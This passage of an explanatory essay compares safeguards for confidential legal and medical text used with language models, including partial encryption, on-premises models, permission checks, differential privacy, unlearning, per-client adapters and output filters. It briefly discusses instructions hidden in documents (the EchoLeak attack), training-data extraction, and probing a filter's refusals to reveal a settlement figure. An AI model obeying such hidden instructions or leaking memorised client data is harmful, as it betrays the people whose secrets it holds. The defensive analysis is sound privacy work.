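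The hospital could also delete the family details and replace the diagnosis with a broader one. That would protect the patient much better and do little harm if the letter only needs its prose tidied, but it would ruin the letter for tasks that depend on the details, such as checking the medication against the diagnosis. Removing identifiers from the settlement memo gives almost no protection, since the supplier would recognise the case anyway.

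### Encrypting the sensitive words

In June 2026 Sheth and colleagues proposed encrypting the sensitive words in medical text and leaving the rest readable. Software on the hospital's computer finds names, numbers, medical terms and other important nouns, and replaces each with a coded string between markers. The hospital keeps the key, so a provider, a thief or a court that obtains the stored text gets only codes in place of those words. The same word always becomes the same code, so a model can learn how the code is used without being given the word.

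The test used four-option multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the best result any model achieved in each setting.

| What the software encrypted | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 76.5% |
| Sensitive words in the question | 68.3% |
| Sensitive words in the question and answers | 57.7% |
| The whole question | 53.8% |
| The whole question and the answers | 39.4% |

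Encrypting only the sensitive words in the question lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, much less than encrypting the whole question did. Each pass through the training data took about 30 per cent longer, and a typical reply took about 15 per cent longer. Every model had first been trained on encrypted text, so a doctor who pastes codes into an ordinary chatbot should not expect similar accuracy.

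The words left readable can still give a secret away. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a patient's test for a coded disease "came back positive", from which a reader could make a good guess at HIV. Using the same code every time also shows where a value recurs. If the supplier had a contract priced at $400,000 and obtained the encrypted version, it could find the code for that price and recognise it in the memo.

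The method suits neither of the invented examples well. A model cannot do arithmetic with a coded settlement figure, so its negotiating plan would suffer. The software also puts the text into lower case and changes words such as "patients" to "patient", which makes it poorly suited to polishing a letter.

### Keeping readable text away from the provider

Running the model on the firm's own hardware prevents more kinds of disclosure than any other safeguard discussed here. No provider stores or reads the text, receives a subpoena for it or shows it to another customer. According to the CCBE, if the machine has no internet connection, the main security risk is losing the data.

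The drawbacks are lower quality and speed. According to the CCBE, small models still perform significantly below the best commercial ones, although the open models that run on a €20,000 system reportedly understand language better than GPT-4o did in 2024. Long documents are slow to process. A hundred pages of evidence come to about 50,000 tokens. A graphics processor costing about €8,000 takes two minutes to process them, then generates fewer than ten tokens a second. Storing the weights less precisely can cut the memory a model needs to a quarter, with a moderate loss of quality.

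Some techniques aim to let a provider run the model without seeing the text. In the strictest version, the provider's computers calculate directly on encrypted data and never decrypt it. Sheth and colleagues say such methods often require too much computing and communication for real clinics, so they encrypt only some words.

Hardware isolation is less demanding. Client text becomes readable only inside a sealed-off part of the processor, which the data centre's staff cannot inspect. The chip can sign a statement of which software is running there, and the firm's computer checks that statement before sending anything. This prevents staff from reading the text and leaves less for a court to demand, provided the software does not write its own logs. The firm still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever examined the software.

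The encryption a provider promises is much weaker protection than either technique if it covers text only on its way to the provider's servers. The CCBE warns that even where a provider promises end-to-end encryption, often neither party can tell at what point a message is decrypted or who can read it afterwards. A lawyer should therefore ask which machine decrypts the text and who controls that machine.

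### Checking permissions before the search

None of these measures stops a retrieval tool from giving the memo to the team that advises the supplier's parent company. To prevent that, the tool has to search only the documents the lawyer is allowed to open, so that the forbidden passage never reaches the model.

A firm can measure how well its tool enforces an ethical wall by putting a decoy memo with an invented figure behind the wall, then asking the tool for the figure in many different ways from accounts on the other side. It should repeat the test whenever a wall changes, since a delay in updating permissions is one of the likelier faults. The main drawback of this safeguard is the staff time it takes. It also makes the tool's answers less useful, because the tool can no longer draw on all the firm's material.

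Permissions also limit the damage from instructions hidden in a document, since an assistant can leak only what its user is allowed to open. But permissions would not have protected the memo from an attack like EchoLeak, because the manufacturer's lawyer is allowed to open it.

### What differential privacy promises

If a firm wants to train on client files, differential privacy is the only safeguard with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change what the trained model does.

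Let D be the firm's training files and D′ the same files with one record missing. Training involves chance, so M(D), the model that comes out, can differ from one run to the next. Let S be any set of possible models, for example all those that answer "$400,000" when someone asks what the manufacturer would accept. Under the definition in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

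Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. Suppose training without the memo would produce a model that names $400,000 by chance in 1 per cent of runs. Ignoring δ, adding the memo can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, this is about 2.7, so the probability can rise to at most about 2.7 per cent. If ε and δ were both 0, adding the memo would make no difference.

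The limit may fail with a small probability, δ (delta). This needs to be well below 1/n, where n is the number of clients in the data. Otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen client's entire file would meet the standard, because each client's chance of exposure would be only 1/n.

The usual method, DP-SGD, adds two steps to ordinary training. It calculates how each record would adjust the model's weights and scales down any adjustment above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the sum of the adjustments before updating the weights. Thousands of documents push the model towards "client" after "Our", so that pattern survives the noise. Only the memo pushes it towards $400,000, so the noise largely masks the memo's effect.

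An attacker cannot get round the guarantee with cleverer prompts, because it covers anything computed from the finished model. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, call this post-processing immunity. Training again on the same files weakens the guarantee. By the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so if a firm trains a new model on those files every month at ε = 1, the total reaches 12 by the end of the year for someone who can query all the models.

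### One document or one client?

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to whatever the firm counts as one record. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that tests on language models mostly count each piece of text as a separate record. A client's file contains many pieces of text, so a guarantee for each one gives weaker protection to the file as a whole.

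If the guarantee covers one document at ε = 1 and the training set contains ten of the manufacturer's documents, taking the client out means removing ten records. Each removal can change the probability by up to a factor of e, so the bound for the client is e^10, or about 22,000. Multiplying the 1 per cent chance of a lucky guess by 22,000 gives far more than 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk in that case. It still does for a secret that is very hard to guess. A model would otherwise guess a random ten-digit account number correctly once in ten billion tries, and the guarantee would keep that chance to at most about one in 450,000, again ignoring δ.

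These are upper limits, and the real leak may be far smaller. A guarantee for one person generally extends to groups in a weaker form that depends on the group's size, according to the *group privacy* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. When δ is above zero, the ε given by standard calculations grows exponentially with the number of documents. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes a tighter analysis in which ε grows almost in proportion to that number, as in the example.

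A lawyer owes secrecy to the client, so safeguards should protect each client's material as a whole. Ganesh and Charles, who work at Google, tested two ways of protecting all of a user's data together. Both first cap the number of examples each user can contribute. One then uses the ordinary private training method with more noise, while the other selects users at random and trains on all their retained examples together. On posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and on news articles, both methods improved a 350-million-parameter model compared with its performance before fine-tuning. The second method usually performed better.

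That is encouraging, but their model was tiny by current standards, and they note that the noise becomes a bigger problem as models grow. The cap would also hurt a law firm whose clients differ greatly in size. With a cap of ten documents per client, a client with 5,000 documents would contribute only 0.2 per cent of them.

The firm also has to identify which records belong to the same client. OpenDP's *The Local Model* points out that protecting each user account gives little protection to a person who opens a new account for every taxi trip. A law firm could make the same mistake by protecting each matter number when one client has six matters. Even protecting each patient would not fully protect the sister of the psychiatrist's patient, because her drinking might appear in her own file, her brother's and her mother's.

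### A model trained this way from the start

Google has trained a complete language model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε at most 2, with δ about one in nine billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers gave the 1-billion-parameter model the openings of about a million passages from its training data and found no memorisation, exact or approximate. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation.

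The safeguard greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11.2 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, against 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or a person. A long letter could span several sequences, and the training mix could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore tested the text that the guarantee protected least, using 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text.

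Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma produced the next 50 exactly for 7.6 per cent of these passages. Gemma 2, a model twice the size with a similar training recipe but no differential privacy, did so for 10.9 per cent. With five tries for each passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent. Diwan and colleagues could not see the model's training data and had no control set of unseen passages, so some matches may have been good predictions rather than memorised text. But one match was a hash, a string of effectively random characters, which VaultGemma could hardly have predicted without memorising it.

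The two results are compatible because a random sample of training text consists mostly of passages that occur once, which the guarantee covers well, whereas Diwan and colleagues deliberately looked at repeated passages. Removing duplicates would help and takes little effort. It would do less for a law firm, whose files repeat the same facts in documents that only partly match. Treating everything from one client as a single unit covers those near-copies without anyone having to find them.

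Sinha and colleagues also criticise the common practice of using differential privacy only for fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's original training data unprotected. This matters less for a law firm, because its clients' memos were presumably never on the public web, so it needs to protect only the fine-tuning data.

### What a stated epsilon does not settle

A firm learns very little from a vendor's claim of differential privacy unless the vendor also gives ε, δ and the unit of data protected. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies use a wider range of ε than academic researchers and often disclose too little about their choices. According to a list of real deployments by the blogger Ted, Apple uses ε = 16 to learn new words for its keyboard suggestions, and the unit protected is one user's data from one day. At that setting, a user's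 data from one day could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to e^16, or about 8.9 million. Apple adds the noise on each person's device, which is a different and harder problem than training a model centrally, but a limit that high would not reassure a law firm's client.

Two models with the same formal privacy guarantee can also leak different amounts of private information. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compares models fine-tuned from the same starting model on the same data, with the same ε and δ, varying only settings such as how fast the model learns. The models differed drastically in how much private information they revealed. Tuning those settings for better performance often made the leaks worse, and vendors have a strong incentive to tune for performance. A firm should therefore ask for extraction tests on the finished model as well as the formal guarantee.

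### Four defences on the same hospital records

Szep and colleagues in Munich made the fairest comparison of defences, testing several on the discharge summaries from their earlier experiment. Besides differential privacy, they tried unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen names, and preference training, which uses pairs of continuations, one with real names and one with the names masked, to train the model to favour the masked version.

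The table gives averages over several runs of the 1-billion-parameter model. The attacker again had the 50 tokens before each name and, in this test, also had the name's first letter.

| Training | Similarity of follow-up plans to the real ones (0 to 1) | Correct names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 |
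| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods reduce direct leakage by only about 40 per cent. This seems to understate the methods' effect, because it counts as leakage the 25 names the model gave correctly before it had been trained on any of these records, which must have been guesses. Ordinary fine-tuning added about 21 correct names, and fine-tuning with differential privacy added about 2.

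Differential privacy did less well on other tests. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it made no real difference. The model gave 50 correct names with it and 48 with ordinary fine-tuning, while the original model had guessed 83 correctly. Preference training reduced the number to 3. That is far fewer than guesswork would produce, so the model has probably learned to withhold names in general, which is useful, but it may still have memorised them.

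The fourth defence, which discouraged the model from learning names during fine-tuning, seems to have backfired. In one run without the first-letter hint, the model gave 2,006 correct answers, compared with one after ordinary fine-tuning. Those answers included only 17 different names, so the model may have been repeating a few common ones.

Differential privacy can also make a model perform much worse when the dataset is small. On the hospital's 2,553 pathology reports, it cut the model's score for extracting information from 0.86 to 0.55. The ordinary model had leaked no names in the main test on those reports, so the hospital would have accepted this large drop for no measured benefit. *DP-SelFT* (2026), which proposes privately fine-tuning only selected layers of a model, still describes the usual loss of quality as substantial.

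Szep and colleagues could not test protection for each patient, because their data did not show which documents belonged to the same person. Their figures also cover only names, although discharge letters contain more sensitive information than names.

### A separate adapter for each client

A firm can avoid mixing clients' material in one model by giving each client its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. In the common version, which Savine explains, fine-tuning leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 (the width of B) needs 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W.

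The firm trains one adapter on the manufacturer's files and loads it only for the manufacturer's team. The team advising the parent company uses a model that was never trained on the memo, so the model cannot leak the figure across the ethical wall through memorisation. If the manufacturer leaves and wants its material destroyed, the firm deletes the adapter and its backups, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

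Small adapters still memorise training data. The Munich models stored everything they learned from patients in adapters of rank 8. Savine found that higher ranks increased memorisation, with diminishing returns, whereas in Munich an eightfold increase in rank led the models to reveal a wider variety of names but not more names in total. Each adapter therefore needs the same protection as the client's file. Using a separate adapter for each client also suits large clients better, because ten documents give a model very little to learn from. A software fault could also load the wrong client's adapter.

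### Filtering the answers

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks text that matches a protected document. It costs little and works with any model, whether the model memorised the text or retrieved it. It works best against long copied passages, which are the easiest leaks to recognise.

A safeguard that catches only exact copies can miss other leaks, including a paraphrase that reveals a settlement figure. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many potentially memorised passages when they also counted near-copies and text with the same meaning.

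A filter that blocks the settlement figure creates a different leak. If an attacker asks in turn whether the manufacturer would accept $300,000, $350,000, $400,000 or $450,000, and the tool refuses only one of the questions, the refusal reveals the figure. To prevent this, the filter would have to refuse all questions about the settlement, including those from the manufacturer's own lawyer. It also needs a list of what to protect, which gathers the firm's secrets in one place.

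### Can a model forget a document?

Retraining without the document is the only general method that certainly removes what a model learned from it. This may be practical for a small model that a hospital fine-tuned itself. The hospital goes back to the original weights, removes the document from the fine-tuning data and trains again. Retraining a provider's main model would be disproportionate for one document. Training even VaultGemma, which has only a billion parameters, took 2,048 specialised chips.

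Approximate unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation. In the method Szep and colleagues used, the software takes the model's own predictions, lowers the score of the token to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the altered predictions. Older methods, which push the model away from the unwanted text, tend to damage its other abilities. The newer method did less damage, but the model's score on the pathology reports still fell from 0.86 to 0.72.

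The Munich researchers unlearned one group of names and then attacked different ones, to see whether the effect would spread. Their figures therefore do not show whether unlearning worked on the names it targeted. When a patient asks a hospital to remove a letter, the test needs to target that letter, with a similar letter that was not in the model's training data as a control.

A model that passes may still hold the information. Similarly, safety training in Ko and colleagues' experiment hid memorised text without removing it.

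Unlearning could also leave a trace. If the software pushes the probability of $400,000 too low, someone who can see the model's probabilities might notice that it is the only round sum near half the demand that looks implausible. The firm also has to keep a copy of the memo to carry out the unlearning, at least until it has finished testing.

### Do the weights contain the letter?

A hospital might delete a patient's discharge letter but keep a model trained on it. Data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, so the patient might demand that the hospital erase the model too. That demand makes sense only if the model's weights contain the patient's data.

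Sinha and colleagues reject that description in a footnote. They write that a model memorises attributes of its training data and can in certain cases generate the text again, but does not hold a copy of it. On that view, the hospital has little left to erase once the letter is gone. The opposing argument, from the 2025 study of books in open models, is that a model's weights must encode a long passage if the model can produce it without having it in the prompt.

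Both sides agree on what the model does but disagree on whether to call it a copy. Like a model, a compressed file has no readable text in it, yet people would still say it contains the document. This comparison fits a passage that a model reproduces in most attempts, but fits poorly when the passage would appear once in many billions of attempts and an attacker needs luck more than access to the weights. Whether a model contains a copy of a particular letter should therefore depend on how easily someone can extract that letter, rather than on a rule about all models.

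The duty of confidentiality depends much less on whether the model's weights count as a copy of the letter. If a colleague can type the patient's town and illness into the hospital's model and learn about the suicide attempt, the hospital has failed to keep the secret either way.
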